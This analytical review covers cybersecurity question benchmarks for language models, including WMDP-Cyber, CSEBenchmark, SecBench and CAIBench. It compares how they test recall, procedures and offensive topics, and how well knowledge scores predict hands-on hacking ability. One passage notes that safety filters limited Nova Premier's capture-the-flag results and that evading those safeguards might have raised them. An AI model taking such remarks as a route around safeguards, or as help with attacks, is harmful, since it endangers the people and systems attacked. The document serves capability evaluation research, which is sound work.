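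Weerawardhena and colleagues also classified the security material in several large, general collections of prompts and answers for training chatbots. Security makes up less than 2% of each collection, but they found its topics much more evenly balanced than those of the tests. This suggests that question writers could find a wider range of topics if they looked beyond standards and catalogues.

### No mapping to NICE or CyBOK

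Nobody seems to have published a mapping of any of these question sets to the NICE Framework or CyBOK, which is surprising because both are free and well known. Existing mappings cover courses and people instead. For example, *A Framework for Mapping Organisational Workforce Knowledge Profile in Cyber Security* (2024) covers the knowledge of an organisation's staff.

IBM's labels can't be mapped to CyBOK areas. Its single category for threats and response covers material from at least four of them: malware, attackers' behaviour, incident management and forensics. The published counts don't show how to divide the category among these areas.

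CSEBenchmark's comparison of models with six real jobs is the nearest thing to a workforce mapping. Wang and colleagues took the requirements from job descriptions at Amazon, Google and Microsoft and matched them by hand to the set's knowledge points. Even the best model for each job had a match score below 90%, which they take as a sign that models don't yet fully meet real job requirements.

This approach improves on a single average because questions that are irrelevant to a job don't affect that job's score. But three companies' job descriptions are a narrow basis for choosing the mix of topics, and they list what an applicant should know without showing how much each item matters. The set also averages only 32 questions per knowledge point, which leaves a margin of error of about 14 percentage points either way, so the scores are more useful for a whole job than for one skill.

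A mapping to CyBOK would face the same problem of size. Covering all 21 knowledge areas with 100 questions each would take at least 2,100 questions. The 500-question version of CyberMetric, which many developers use, would average about 24 per area. SecBench, CS-Eval and the full CyberMetric have enough questions in total, but they might well have almost none in some areas, such as formal methods or physical-layer security.

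## Definitions and recall against procedures and tools

Counting questions by topic doesn't show what kind of knowledge they require. For example, two questions about cloud audit logs, which record who changed what in a cloud service, would both count towards cloud security. One might ask what an audit log records, which someone could answer from a glossary. The other might describe a storage folder that became public at 14:05 and ask what an analyst should look up next to find out who changed the setting, which requires some understanding of how an investigation works.

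People answer a recall item by remembering a fact or definition. A procedural item is about how to carry out an operation. A question set can contain any mixture of the two in any domain.

Teachers often describe this difference with Bloom's taxonomy, which dates from 1956 and now has six levels: remembering, understanding, applying, analysing, evaluating and creating. The revised version also divides knowledge into factual, conceptual, procedural and metacognitive types (*AgentBnB*, 2025). The level can change while the topic stays the same. *Automated Benchmark Generation from Domain Guidelines Informed by Bloom's Taxonomy* (2026) turns each of 5,000 classroom scenarios into four questions, one for each of the first four levels. At the lowest level, the options name teaching principles, such as using retrieval practice to strengthen memory. At higher levels, the same principle is presented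 as an action, such as starting the class with a short quiz.

### Levels in SecBench and CS-Eval

Jing and colleagues had GPT-4 label every SecBench question as either "knowledge retention" or "logical reasoning". It labeled 90.8% of the multiple-choice questions and 36.6% of the short-answer questions as knowledge retention, and the rest as logical reasoning.

Reasoning questions make up 9.2% of SecBench. That is about 4,100 questions, nearly as many as in all of CS-Eval, and enough to measure reasoning precisely. But they barely affect the overall score. GPT-4o scored 91.8% on knowledge retention and 82.8% on reasoning, and its overall score was 91.0%.

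The labels are loose, though. SecBench labels its question about shutting down a risky file-transfer service as reasoning, but anyone who remembers the definition of risk avoidance can answer it. The labels also don't identify procedural questions, since a model can answer some of those from memory, such as which option to add to a command. Nobody seems to have counted the procedural questions in SecBench, and the 9.2% doesn't measure their share.

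Yu and colleagues designed CS-Eval with three levels. The knowledge level covers the benchmark's 11 subject categories. The capabilities level covers general skills such as code analysis, reasoning and summarising, and the application level covers practical work such as reading logs and analysing malware. They don't say how many questions each level has.

Their examples show that practical questions can be easy. One lists the events of an employee's morning, starting with a login from a device she had never used before, and the model has to identify the first sign of abnormal behaviour. The answer seems to be the first event on the list. In a harder example, the model is given code with a missing permission check and has to choose which of four places to insert the check.

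Siddiq, Sekerak and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Software Security Comprehension of Large Language Models*, say that CyberMetric, SecEval and SecQA focus heavily on factual recall. Levi and colleagues also say that the 2,000-question CyberMetric tests "declarative" knowledge, meaning facts that someone can state. Both descriptions are plausible, but neither team counted the questions by type. General tests for language models seem to have the same problem. *Cognitive Profiling of LRMs' Reasoning Traces Using Bloom's Taxonomy* (2026) cites a study that found them uneven across Bloom's levels.

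### How CSEBenchmark separates kinds of knowledge

CSEBenchmark gives much better evidence, because Wang and colleagues built it around this distinction. They merged three roadmaps into 345 knowledge points. Two of the roadmaps came from roadmap.sh, a popular website of learning plans, and the third came from an online community of hackers and programmers. Two security practitioners then labeled each point by how an expert needs to master it, and a more experienced expert settled disagreements.

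The practitioners labelled 121 points factual, 136 conceptual and 88 procedural. Factual points, such as web status codes, only need memorising. Conceptual points, such as an encryption protocol, require an understanding of how something works. Procedural points, such as using Wireshark, a program for inspecting network traffic, take hands-on practice.

Wang and colleagues chose different sources for each type: short descriptions for facts, textbooks and reputable websites for concepts, and official manuals or tutorials for procedures. GPT-4 Turbo listed the topics in each text and wrote five questions per topic. Reviewers found problems in 1,726 of the 11,468 questions left after duplicates were removed, including 384 wrong answers. They corrected 1,308 and dropped the other 418, which left 11,050.

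Manuals are long, so they produced most of the questions:

| Type | Knowledge points | Questions | GPT-4o | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factual | 121 | 660 | 94.9% | 86.1% |
| Conceptual | 136 | 2,386 | 94.8% | 88.6% |
| Procedural | 88 | 8,004 | 81.8% | 62.2% |
| **All** | **345** | **11,050** | **85.4%** | **69.3%** |

About a quarter of the points on CSEBenchmark's list are procedural, but they account for 72% of its questions. Just 12 points, on web technologies and programming languages, account for 43%. The benchmark therefore does not have the usual excess of definition questions, but many of its procedural questions are about ordinary programming.

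### What the 12 models could and couldn't do

GPT-4o had the best overall accuracy, at 85.42%, followed by Deepseek-V3 at 84.92%. To get credit for a question, a model had to answer it correctly 20 times, five with the right option in each of four positions. This strict scoring nearly eliminates lucky guesses, but it also means that the scores aren't comparable with those from ordinary tests. In a manual check, the program that extracted the models' answers was right only about 92% of the time, so some correct answers may have been marked wrong.

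All 12 models did worst on procedural questions. This also helps explain the differences between subdomains:

| Subdomain | Questions | Procedural share | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud | 219 | 0% | 97.3% |
| Fundamental IT | 161 | 16% | 95.7% |
| Networking | 1,065 | 13% | 92.4% |
| Programming | 2,536 | 100% | 89.0% |
| Web | 2,202 | 100% | 86.2% |
| Operating systems | 1,108 | 59% | 82.7% |
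| Security skills | 3,759 | 65% | 80.3% |

Wang and colleagues conclude that the best models are close to expert level in cloud, fundamental IT and networking. But these three subdomains have the smallest shares of procedural questions. None of the 219 cloud questions is procedural, so GPT-4o's 97.3% on them shows that it knew the terms and concepts, but not whether it could configure a cloud service or investigate a break-in.

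GPT-4o was also weaker on the procedures closest to security work than its procedural average suggests. It got about 6,550 of the 8,004 procedural questions right, including about 4,155 of the 4,738 on programming and the web. Three-quarters of the other 3,266 questions are about security skills. GPT-4o got about 2,395 of those 3,266 right, or 73%, which is more than 20 points below its score on facts and concepts.

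At least one model reached 90% on 230 of the 257 factual and conceptual points, but on only 46 of the 88 procedural ones. The models handled everyday commands such as ping and grep well. No model reached 80% on 29 points, 24 of which are procedural. They include Wireshark, the forensic program Autopsy and the website-testing tool Burp Suite. Wang and colleagues attribute the gaps to specialised tools and uncommon commands that rarely appear in training data. This explanation fits most of the list, but the list also includes SQL, the standard database language, and common Windows commands.

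Some of the low scores may result from flawed questions. One question asks for a measure to improve the security of a system that uses local authentication, where each machine checks logins itself. The official answer is SSL, an encryption protocol, but another option, centralised user management, seems at least as defensible.

Deepseek-R1, a model that reasons step by step before answering, scored 80.6%, below the Deepseek-V3 model it was built on. Wang and colleagues suggest that reasoning can't make up for missing knowledge. They may be right, but the comparison was uneven, because they tested R1 with only one style of prompt and took each of the other models' best score from three.

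The newest model in the study dates from January 2025, and nobody seems to have published CSEBenchmark scores for later ones, so the accuracies are a poor guide to what current models know. All 12 models did worse on procedures than on definitions. That pattern is more likely to still hold, but it needs retesting too.

### Supplying the missing knowledge

Wang and colleagues also tested whether filling gaps in a model's knowledge would improve its results on other benchmarks. They ran GPT-4o and three Llama models on two tests of finding flaws in code, VulDetectBench and SecLLMHolmes, and on CTIBench's vulnerability-matching task. They then repeated only the questions each model had got wrong, adding to the prompt the five most relevant question-and-answer pairs from CSEBenchmark topics on which that model was weak.

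Errors fell in every case. Llama-3.1-8B's errors on VulDetectBench dropped from 373 to 59, the 84% improvement that the paper highlights. GPT-4o improved much less, from 405 errors to 343 on the same test and from 248 to 226 on vulnerability matching.

The 84% figure is weak evidence because the experiment repeated only the questions that models had answered wrong, so it couldn't detect whether the extra text also turned right answers into wrong ones. Suppose a test asks whether code is vulnerable or safe, and a model always answers "safe". If the extra text makes it always answer "vulnerable", it will correct every error but get every other question wrong. The study also had no comparison in which models received irrelevant text or just a second try.

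The vulnerability-matching results are smaller, with 8% to 15% of errors corrected, but more convincing, because a changed answer is unlikely to be right by luck when there are hundreds of weakness types to choose from. These results suggest that missing knowledge causes some failures on practical tasks, though probably not most.

### When standards questions are hard

Recall questions can be hard. Keppler and colleagues tested 45 models on CyberCertBench and older question sets, and accuracy fell sharply on questions about formal standards or one company's products.

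| Set | Subject | Questions | Best score | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CyberMetric-80 | General security | 80 | 100% | 97.5% |
| Cisco | Networking | 200 | 91.5% | 85.5% |
| Fortinet ICS/SCADA | Industrial security concepts | 43 | 88.4% | 88.4% |
| ISA/IEC 62443 | Formal industrial standard | 53 | 81.1% | 69.8% |
| Fortinet NSE | Configuring Fortinet products | 141 | 62.4% | 53.2% |

ISA/IEC 62443 is a family of standards for securing industrial control systems. One hard question asks which activities belong to the "assess" phase of its security lifecycle. This governance question requires only recall, but the model has to know the standard's exact terms. GPT-5 got 37 of the 53 questions right, only two more than the much older GPT-3.5 Turbo. It also led by only two on the 141 Fortinet product questions, where it got 75 right and GPT-3.5 Turbo got 73.

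Keppler and colleagues think that training data contains relatively little about formal standards and products like these. The format may also matter, because many of the harder Fortinet questions have several right answers, and a model gets credit only if it selects all of them and nothing else.

The standards questions vary a lot in difficulty. To make a harder version of the test, Keppler and colleagues removed questions that at least two of three small models answered correctly, including 24 of the 53 on ISA/IEC 62443. Some of the easy questions are about basic facts, such as what phishing is.

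They also had GPT-5 describe what made questions easy or hard. It linked easy questions to simple recall, medium ones to applying ideas, and hard ones to vendor details and formal standards. These descriptions sound reasonable but predict difficulty poorly. A model that used them to sort new questions into three difficulty levels scored 39% on a combined accuracy measure, compared with 33% for random guessing. The gaps between the sets' scores are stronger evidence, though with 53 questions the margin of error is more than ten points. The newest models tested date from 2025, so the best scores may now be higher.

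### Are recall questions worthless?

*Cybersecurity AI Benchmark (CAIBench)* (2025) and *A Survey of LLM-Driven Penetration Testing* (2026) both question whether a model that scores well on knowledge tests can apply that knowledge.

The best evidence for this objection comes from *Measuring and Augmenting Large Language Models for Solving Capture-the-Flag Challenges* (Ji, Wu and colleagues, 2025). In capture-the-flag competitions, players break into deliberately vulnerable systems to find a hidden piece of text. The researchers collected 1,996 pieces of technical knowledge from players' written solutions and made a multiple-choice question from each. They then removed the options to create an open-ended version.

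GPT-4o scored 87.8% with answer options and 50.7% without them. Part of the drop reflects strict marking, since an open-ended answer counted as correct only if it would work without changes. The gap between models was also smaller with options. Llama-3-70B trailed GPT-4o by 1.3 points on the multiple-choice questions and by 14 points on the open-ended ones.

Siddiq and colleagues found a similar pattern when they tested models at all six of Bloom's levels. GPT-5 Mini scored about ten points higher than the small Llama 3.1 model on multiple-choice recall. On a fifth-level task, writing reports on the threats facing 26 web applications, GPT-5 Mini averaged 93 out of 100 and Llama 49 at best. GPT-5 Mini's score on this task is an exception to the researchers' conclusion that performance drops at the higher levels.

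These results are a good reason not to choose between capable models on recall alone. Recall questions are still useful, because they can help explain why a model failed a practical test. Ji and colleagues examined records of earlier capture-the-flag experiments and found that models often failed because software was missing, even when they had identified the right technique. Since a failed task doesn't show whether the model lacked knowledge or tools, it makes sense to use both kinds of test, as Meta does.

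Some work also depends mostly on recall. A compliance officer may only need to know what a standard requires, and an assistant that gets this wrong doesn't help, however well it reasons.

Recall questions lose much of their value once nearly every model can answer them. In Keppler and colleagues' tests, 38 of the 45 models scored above 90% on CyberMetric-80, which makes it nearly useless for choosing among models, but scores on ISA/IEC 62443 ranged from 32% to 81%.

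## Exploitation, reverse engineering and cloud attacks

Several cyber question sets have hundreds of questions about exploitation, although many of these questions seem to describe attacks without asking how to carry them out. Most general sets have little or nothing on reverse engineering. Questions about attacking cloud services are scarce almost everywhere, even in tests designed to measure hacking.

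| Set | Exploitation | Reverse engineering | Cloud attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| CyberMetric | 1,000 on penetration testing | No group | Unknown; about 185 on any cloud topic |
| SecEval | 475 on penetration testing, 48 on memory safety | None | No topic |
| CS-Eval | 618, including vulnerability management | No category | No category |
| SecBench | No domain | No domain | Unknown; about 2,150 on any cloud topic |
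| WMDP-Cyber, first release | 272, plus many of the 1,455 on finding weaknesses and building exploits | 410 on machine code | No category |

If a question set has no category for a subject, readers can't look up a score for that subject, even though the set may include questions on it.

### Exploitation

People who exploit flaws need to know the common types of flaw, how programs arrange data in memory, which protections modern systems have, and where those protections fall short.

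*SecEval* labels 475 questions, 22% of its set, as penetration testing. That is enough to measure a model's accuracy on them to within about four percentage points, so it is wrong to call the topic "barely covered" based on the number of questions.

The questions draw on the ATT&CK and D3FEND catalogues. A question based on an ATT&CK entry might ask what attackers gain from a method, how to detect it, or which defence would stop it. A model could answer all of these without knowing how to carry out the attack.

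The scores also suggest that the penetration testing questions are mostly descriptive. SecEval gives results for ten models from 2023, and nine of them did better on penetration testing than on any other topic. Yi-6B, a small open model that almost certainly couldn't have carried out a real penetration test, got 69% of these questions right, compared with 54% overall. On memory safety, the topic closest to writing exploits, it got 35%, though that topic has only 48 questions. The 475 penetration testing questions are public, so reading a sample would show how many are about carrying out a test.

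Penetration testing and exploit writing are also different skills. *Benchmarking Practices in LLM-driven Offensive Security* (Happe and Cito, 2025) mentions that OSCP, a well-known certification for penetration testers, used to focus on writing exploits but now gives more attention to web flaws and to Active Directory, which manages accounts on many corporate networks. A question set could therefore test penetration testers fairly and still contain almost nothing on turning a newly found memory flaw into a working attack.

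### Reverse engineering

A reverse engineer needs to read machine instructions, recognise how a compiler has translated source code into them, and understand the file formats that hold programs. A malware analyst also needs to know how malware writers try to hide what their code does.

In their paper's summary, Tihanyi and colleagues name cryptography, reverse engineering and risk assessment as examples of topics that make security hard to master. Cryptography has its own group of 1,500 questions in CyberMetric, and risk assessment fits easily into the two governance groups. Reverse engineering doesn't appear in the table of groups. The 1,000 questions on penetration testing may include some on it, but CyberMetric can't show whether a model is good at it. SecEval, by contrast, states that it leaves the subject out.

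A newer test, CyberSOCEval, comes closer, with multiple-choice questions about malware. It is part of a collection of security tests from Meta. According to SentinelOne's *LLMs in the SOC (Part 1)*, the questions use real logs from malware that ran in a sandbox, an isolated system where it can do no harm. A second part covers 45 reports on attackers. Questions can have several right answers, which makes guessing harder.

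CyberSOCEval's malware questions test an analyst's work, since the model has to interpret evidence. But a log records only what a program did on one occasion. Reverse engineers read the code to find out what else it could do, for instance on a particular date or on a particular company's network. CyberSOCEval therefore covers malware analysis better than reverse engineering.

### Cloud attacks

A count by topic combines cloud questions that test knowledge of attacks with others that are closer to governance. The governance kind includes questions on "shared responsibility", the division of security duties between a cloud provider and its customer, which many courses teach. Such a question might ask whether the provider or the customer has to update the operating system on a rented virtual machine. A question about attacks might list the permissions of a minor account and ask which permission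 an intruder could use to become an administrator.

No published count separates cloud attack questions from other cloud questions, so the totals give only an upper limit on the number about attacks. IBM's labeller found 37 cloud questions in the 2,000-question CyberMetric. Even if all of them were about attacks, they would be too few for a useful score. CSEBenchmark's 219 cloud questions don't make up for this shortage, because none is procedural.

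SecBench may be the exception, because if just a tenth of its roughly 2,150 cloud questions were about attacks, it would have over 200, enough for a rough score. Someone would have to read the cloud questions and pick out the ones about attacks, and the published score for the domain would still mostly reflect other topics.

Hands-on tests have much the same gap. Happe and Cito reviewed 18 collections of practical hacking tasks in research published up to May 2025. They sorted the targets into Linux, Windows, web and "other", with no column for cloud services. Newer collections may cover cloud attacks better, but for that period neither kind of test provided much information about them.

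### WMDP-Cyber

WMDP-Cyber shows that multiple-choice questions can cover reverse engineering. Li and colleagues give this breakdown of the first release, with its 2,225 questions:

| Part | Questions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Background knowledge | 295 | 13.3% |
| Gathering information about a target | 21 | 0.9% |
| Finding weaknesses and building exploits: machine code | 410 | 18.4% |
| The same stage: reviewing functions | 380 | 17.1% |
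| The same stage: network packets | 300 | 13.5% |
| The same stage: other | 365 | 16.4% |
| Breaking in | 272 | 12.2% |
| Keeping control afterwards | 182 | 8.2% |

Almost two-thirds of the questions are about finding weaknesses and building exploits. Many of them require the model to do a small piece of this work by reasoning about code or interpreting raw data. Li and colleagues also included some very simple exploit-writing tasks. The questions on the last two stages are about well-known attack tools and may depend more on recall.

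The current version has 238 fewer cyber questions. The published benchmark has 3,668 questions across its three subjects, as Inspect Evals also lists. *Evaluating the Critical Risks of Amazon's Nova Premier* (Krishna, Mehrabi and colleagues, 2025) gives 1,273 for biology and 408 for chemistry, which leaves 1,987 for cyber. Li and colleagues removed cyber questions for being too long, so most of the removed questions probably contained code. Even if all 238 came from the machine-code part, 172 questions would remain there.

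Scores from the first release show that a general security test can miss differences between models on offensive questions. GPT-4 and Yi-34B, an open model, scored about the same on MMLU Computer Security (84.5% and 84.0%), but GPT-4 was clearly ahead on WMDP-Cyber (51.8% and 45.8%), which covers offensive topics. WMDP-Cyber's larger size partly explains why it showed a gap, because a test of about 100 questions can't reliably detect a six-point difference.

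WMDP-Cyber has only 21 questions on gathering information, which is too few to measure that stage. A model that got half of them right would have a margin of error of about 21 percentage points. WMDP-Cyber also has no cloud category. Li and colleagues collected text on its topics from GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and their search terms include hardware, firmware and network attacks but nothing about cloud services.

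The question set also excludes the most dangerous knowledge, because a public test full of it would help attackers. The questions cover knowledge that leads up to it or is closely related. For example, reverse engineering is included because people need it to find new flaws, but the ability to attack a power grid is excluded.

This makes WMDP-Cyber a proxy, and the evidence that the proxy works comes from biology. Li and colleagues removed 122 biology questions that they considered too sensitive to publish. They tested two models on these questions before and after training the models to forget hazardous knowledge, and the scores were similar to those on the public biology questions. They report no such check for cyber. A model that can't read machine code will plausibly struggle to attack compiled programs, but that doesn't show that WMDP-Cyber scores track the ability to do harm.

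### OCCULT

*OCCULT* (Kouremetis, Dotter and colleagues, 2025), from MITRE, the non-profit that maintains ATT&CK, describes how to design evaluations for offensive cyber operations and includes three example tests. One of these, the Threat Actor Competency Test for LLMs (TACTL), uses multiple-choice questions that describe a scenario and test knowledge of the methods attackers use.

The basic version has 30 questions covering 44 ATT&CK methods, according to Cyber Security News' *MITRE Details New Framework OCCULT for Managing AI Security Threats*. Details such as usernames and network addresses change at random, so a model can't rely on memorised wording. *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (2025) notes that it is hard to write questions that both resist memorisation and reflect real offensive work. Randomising the details addresses only the first of these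 requirements.

DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese open-weight model, got all 30 questions right. On a longer version with 183 questions, it got 168 right (91.8%), while GPT-4o got 156 (85.2%). The models did worst on two ways of obtaining passwords on corporate networks, averaging below 50%. That result may rest on very few questions, because there would be only about four per method if the longer version covered only the same 44 methods and each question dealt with one.

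TACTL leaves out much of what WMDP-Cyber includes. It is based on ATT&CK, which mainly describes what attackers do to the systems they target, so its questions are unlikely to cover reading machine code or finding new flaws. Cyber Security News reports that MITRE hoped outside contributors would extend OCCULT to cloud services, connected devices and previously unknown flaws. Together, TACTL and WMDP-Cyber cover exploitation and reverse engineering reasonably well, but include very little on the cloud.

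MITRE's researchers don't treat TACTL as sufficient either. SC Media's *Researchers pitch OCCULT for managing AI security threats* quotes them as writing that "simply testing knowledge recall or memory is insufficient". In OCCULT's other two tests, models analyse possible attack routes through a made-up corporate network and act as attackers in a simulated one.

### What developers rely on

Reports from 2025 and 2026 suggest that evaluators still use question sets as supporting evidence of a model's offensive ability but rely more on hands-on tasks. Krishna and colleagues at Amazon used both to evaluate Nova Premier in 2025, pooling several public sets of security questions and adding 40 capture-the-flag challenges. Nova Premier did clearly better than its predecessor on the questions but no better on the challenges. Amazon's own security staff also tried to get it to write malware and find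 new flaws. The company concluded that the model was safe to release.

Krishna and colleagues take this as a sign that more knowledge didn't bring more ability to attack, but their account of the challenges makes that less certain. Of the six attempts they describe in detail, Nova Premier completed only one, a simple reverse-engineering task. In the other five, it worked out a sensible approach but stopped short. A safety filter blocked one of these, and the researchers think safety training may explain several of the others. The result therefore reflects both the model's ability and its safeguards, and someone who got around the safeguards might have had more success.

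The same report shows that a knowledge test can also miss an improvement. In biology, Nova Premier scored only two points higher than its predecessor on WMDP's multiple-choice questions, but 14 points higher on questions about correcting errors in laboratory procedures.

Meta and xAI also reported practical results alongside WMDP-Cyber scores in 2026. xAI then dropped WMDP-Cyber from its cyber tests for Grok 4.6. Grok 4.20 had already scored 91%, and having so little room left to improve is a good reason to stop using the test.

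Anthropic's *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) matched real cases of AI misuse to ATT&CK. It argues that the results challenge the assumption that an attacker's technical sophistication or range of methods shows how dangerous that attacker is. If that is right, covering more ATT&CK methods would make a question set more complete but not necessarily a better measure of risk.

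Risk research still uses question sets. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) lists CTIBench, CyberSOCEval and SECURE among its benchmarks, alongside practical tests of penetration testing. But the few company reports described here all include hands-on evidence, and none bases its judgement of offensive risk on a question set alone.

### Knowledge scores beside practical scores

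*Cybersecurity AI Benchmark (CAIBench)*, from the security company Alias Robotics, gives the most direct comparison of the two kinds of test. The company ran models on three familiar question sets and on hands-on challenges. Four models have scores for both:

| Model | SecEval | CTIBench, multiple-choice | CTIBench, vulnerability matching | CyberMetric | Basic challenges | Cybench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
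| alias1 | 72% | 73% | 74% | 89% | 67% | 31% |
| alias0 | 78% | 75% | 74% | 88% | 67% | 14% |
| GPT-5 | 70% | 73% | 61% | 87% | 58% | 28% |
| Qwen3-32B | 71% | 67% | 63% | 88% | 45% | 10% |

The models' CyberMetric scores differ by only two points, but alias1 solved three times as many challenges as Qwen3-32B on Cybench, the harder collection of hacking challenges. Averaging the four knowledge scores doesn't predict Cybench results much better. GPT-5 and Qwen3-32B average about 73% and 72%, though GPT-5 solved nearly three times as many Cybench challenges. The model with the highest knowledge average, alias0, solved fewer than half as many Cybench challenges as alias1.

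The paper concludes that knowing about security doesn't imply being able to attack or defend. The figures fit that conclusion, but four models are too few to measure how closely knowledge and ability are related, and Alias Robotics also made two of them. The paper gives the number of Cybench challenges as both 35 and 38, and with either number a score of 31% has a margin of error of about 15 points. The gap between alias1 and GPT-5 could therefore be due to chance, while the gap between alias1 and Qwen3-32B is more convincing.

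GPT-5 scored 70% on SecEval's knowledge questions, but SecEval's own results give 79% for GPT-4 Turbo, a much weaker model from 2023. The two teams probably asked the questions or marked the answers differently, which is a reason not to read much into gaps of a few points.

A bigger uncertainty is whether models did badly on Cybench because they couldn't apply what they knew, or because they lacked knowledge that the question sets didn't cover. Cybench includes reverse engineering and exploit writing, but SecEval has no reverse-engineering questions, CyberMetric has no group for them, and CTIBench is about known attack methods and flaws. Adding WMDP-Cyber to the comparison would help separate the two explanations. If its scores predicted Cybench results much better than CyberMetric's did, the topic mix would be part of the problem.

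The practical scores are also out of date, so low scores are weak evidence of how dangerous current systems are. All the models in CAIBench are from 2025, and the best of them solved 46% of the Cybench challenges. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) compared people with AI agents, which can carry out a series of steps by themselves, and found that the AI of April 2026 made hacking ability available to far more people than the models of 2025 had. In an earlier study by the same organisation, RAND, AI gave people no measurable help.

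### When thin coverage matters

Gaps in a question set do limited harm if hands-on tests decide how dangerous a model is. Cybench measures whether a model can reverse engineer a program, and a category missing from CyberMetric doesn't change the Cybench result. A developer who has run good practical tests of exploitation, reverse engineering and cloud attacks could drop the question sets from the risk assessment and lose little except some help in explaining failures.

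The gaps matter more when evaluators use a knowledge score to decide whether to run practical tests. Such screening is attractive because question sets are easier to run. A developer can start WMDP-Cyber in Inspect Evals with a single command, while hands-on tests need vulnerable systems, tools and more time. Screening could work because, as Li and colleagues argue, a model with a low score probably lacks the knowledge to help an attacker.

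That reasoning holds only if the questions are about attacks. Suppose a small model trained specifically for hacking answers 85% of attack questions correctly and 50% of everything else. It would score about 54% on CyberMetric, where 10% of the questions are on penetration testing. It would score about 80% on WMDP-Cyber, if everything except the background questions counts as attack knowledge. A developer who ran practical tests only on models scoring above 60% would test this model if they used WMDP-Cyber, but not if they used CyberMetric.

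Nearly all of the largest models do well on CyberMetric, so screening with it would send them all on to practical testing, which is safe but saves no work. WMDP-Cyber may be developing the same problem, since Grok 4.20 scored 91% on it. Screening with either set now makes most sense for smaller models, which are also more likely to get a falsely reassuring score.

Practical tests also have thin coverage. Half of the collections Happe and Cito reviewed had 15 tasks or fewer, and only two included traditional challenges such as reverse engineering and exploit writing. With 15 tasks, the score of a model that solves about half has a margin of error of around 25 percentage points. Irregular's *CyScenarioBench* argues that existing cyber tests are gradually becoming too easy for leading models, and that tests of isolated tasks miss the complexity of real attacks. Irregular had an interest in saying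 this because it was introducing its own test, but the rising scores support it.

*PACEbench* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) was designed to make practical tests more realistic. Its 32 tasks range from breaking into a single machine to working through a network one machine at a time. Some networks include machines with no known flaw, so the model must work out which to attack. Three tasks put a firewall in front of a vulnerable website, and none of the seven models tested got past it. The tasks cover planning and persistence far better than any question set could, but none of the four scenarios is about cloud services. A few hundred well-chosen questions on cloud attacks would still add something that neither existing question sets nor practical tests provide.

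## What the mix does to scores, and how to correct it

A question set's overall score is a weighted average, so a model's accuracy in each domain is enough to calculate the model's score under a different topic mix. SecBench works well as an example because Jing and colleagues published the accuracy of 16 models in all nine domains. The table shows three OpenAI models from 2024. Their figures illustrate the arithmetic and don't indicate how current models perform.

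| SecBench domain | Share of questions | GPT-4o | o1-preview | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security management | 17.0% | 90.3% | 88.4% | 88.1% |
| Application security | 15.9% | 94.1% | 92.0% | 92.8% |
| Network and infrastructure security | 14.7% | 88.7% | 89.5% | 84.7% |
| Security standards and regulations | 14.4% | 90.5% | 87.9% | 88.9% |
| Endpoint and host security | 14.0% | 93.5% | 91.3% | 92.9% |
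| Data security | 11.6% | 90.3% | 89.1% | 88.3% |
| Identity and access control | 5.5% | 89.6% | 88.3% | 86.9% |
| Cloud security | 4.8% | 90.0% | 88.0% | 87.3% |
| Fundamental software and hardware technology | 2.1% | 84.4% | 91.2% | 75.8% |
| **Published overall score** | | **90.99%** | **89.52%** | **88.79%** |
| **Score with equal weights** | 11.1% each | **90.17%** | **89.50%** | **87.30%** |

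GPT-4o leads o1-preview by 1.5 points overall but trails it by 6.8 points on fundamental software and hardware. That domain has about 940 questions, so the 6.8-point difference is unlikely to be due to chance. But the domain is only 2.1% of the set, so o1-preview's advantage there narrows the overall gap by only 0.14 points.

To find the weight at which the order reverses, suppose that the other eight domains share the remaining weight equally. GPT-4o averages 90.89% on those eight and o1-preview averages 89.29%, a lead of 1.60 points for GPT-4o. If w is the weight on fundamental software and hardware, the two models tie when:

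(1 − w) × 1.60 = w × 6.80

This gives a w of about 19%. Equal weights put only 11% on the domain, so GPT-4o stays ahead, though its lead shrinks to 0.7 points. The threshold is lower if the test also has many questions on networks and infrastructure, the only other domain where o1-preview is ahead. If that domain makes up 30% of the test, o1-preview takes the lead once fundamental software and hardware reaches 13%. A team that looks after servers and firmware might reasonably want a mix like that.

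Weighting the domains equally affects GPT-4o-mini's score more because it did so badly in the smallest domain. Its published score is 0.7 points below o1-preview's, but with equal weights the gap grows to 2.2 points.

Topic may not fully explain o1-preview's advantage on fundamental software and hardware. The model also beat GPT-4o by 2.7 points on SecBench's English questions and 3.1 points on its reasoning questions. If this domain has a larger share of either kind than the others, some of the gap comes from that difference. There is no published breakdown of SecBench's domains by language or level to check this.

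Language may matter more than topic to someone choosing between GPT-4o and o1-preview. About 80% of SecBench's multiple-choice questions are in Chinese, and GPT-4o leads by 2.1 points on those. The order would reverse if about 43% of the questions were in English, a smaller share than an English-speaking company would want. Question format matters too. On SecBench's short-answer questions, which GPT-4o-mini graded, o1-preview scored higher than GPT-4o in all nine domains, so no choice of topic weights could put GPT-4o ahead.

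### How far a new mix can move a score

There is a quick way to check whether the mix could matter for a particular model. The distance D between two mixes, introduced with the published counts, limits how much the overall score can change:

|S′ − S| ≤ D × (a_max − a_min)

Here S and S′ are the scores under the old and new mixes, and a_max and a_min are the model's accuracies in its best and worst domains. The formula holds because the score changes most when all the weight that moves goes from the model's worst domain to its best, or the reverse.

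The distance between SecBench's own mix and equal weights is about 0.21. GPT-4o-mini's best and worst domains are 17.1 points apart, so equal weights could change its score by at most 3.6 points. They changed it by 1.5. The best and worst domains of Tencent's Hunyuan-Turbo, the top model in the study, are 4.7 points apart, so its score could change by at most 1 point. It changed by 0.3.

### When the mix hardly matters

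The mix of topics is mostly a minor worry when comparing general-purpose models that differ a lot in ability, because a model that is good at one part of security is usually good at the others.

The 16 SecBench models form 120 pairs. Weighting the nine domains equally reverses the order in only two pairs, and the published overall scores in each were less than 0.3 points apart. In 85 pairs, one model is ahead in all nine domains, so no set of weights could reverse the order. In the other 35 pairs, the published overall scores are at most about 3.5 points apart. As a rough guide for these models, changing the mix of domains could often reverse a one-point lead but never a four-point lead.

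CSEBenchmark gives a similar result. Its seven subdomains range from 161 to 3,759 questions, but weighting them equally does not change the ranking of the 12 models that Wang and colleagues tested.

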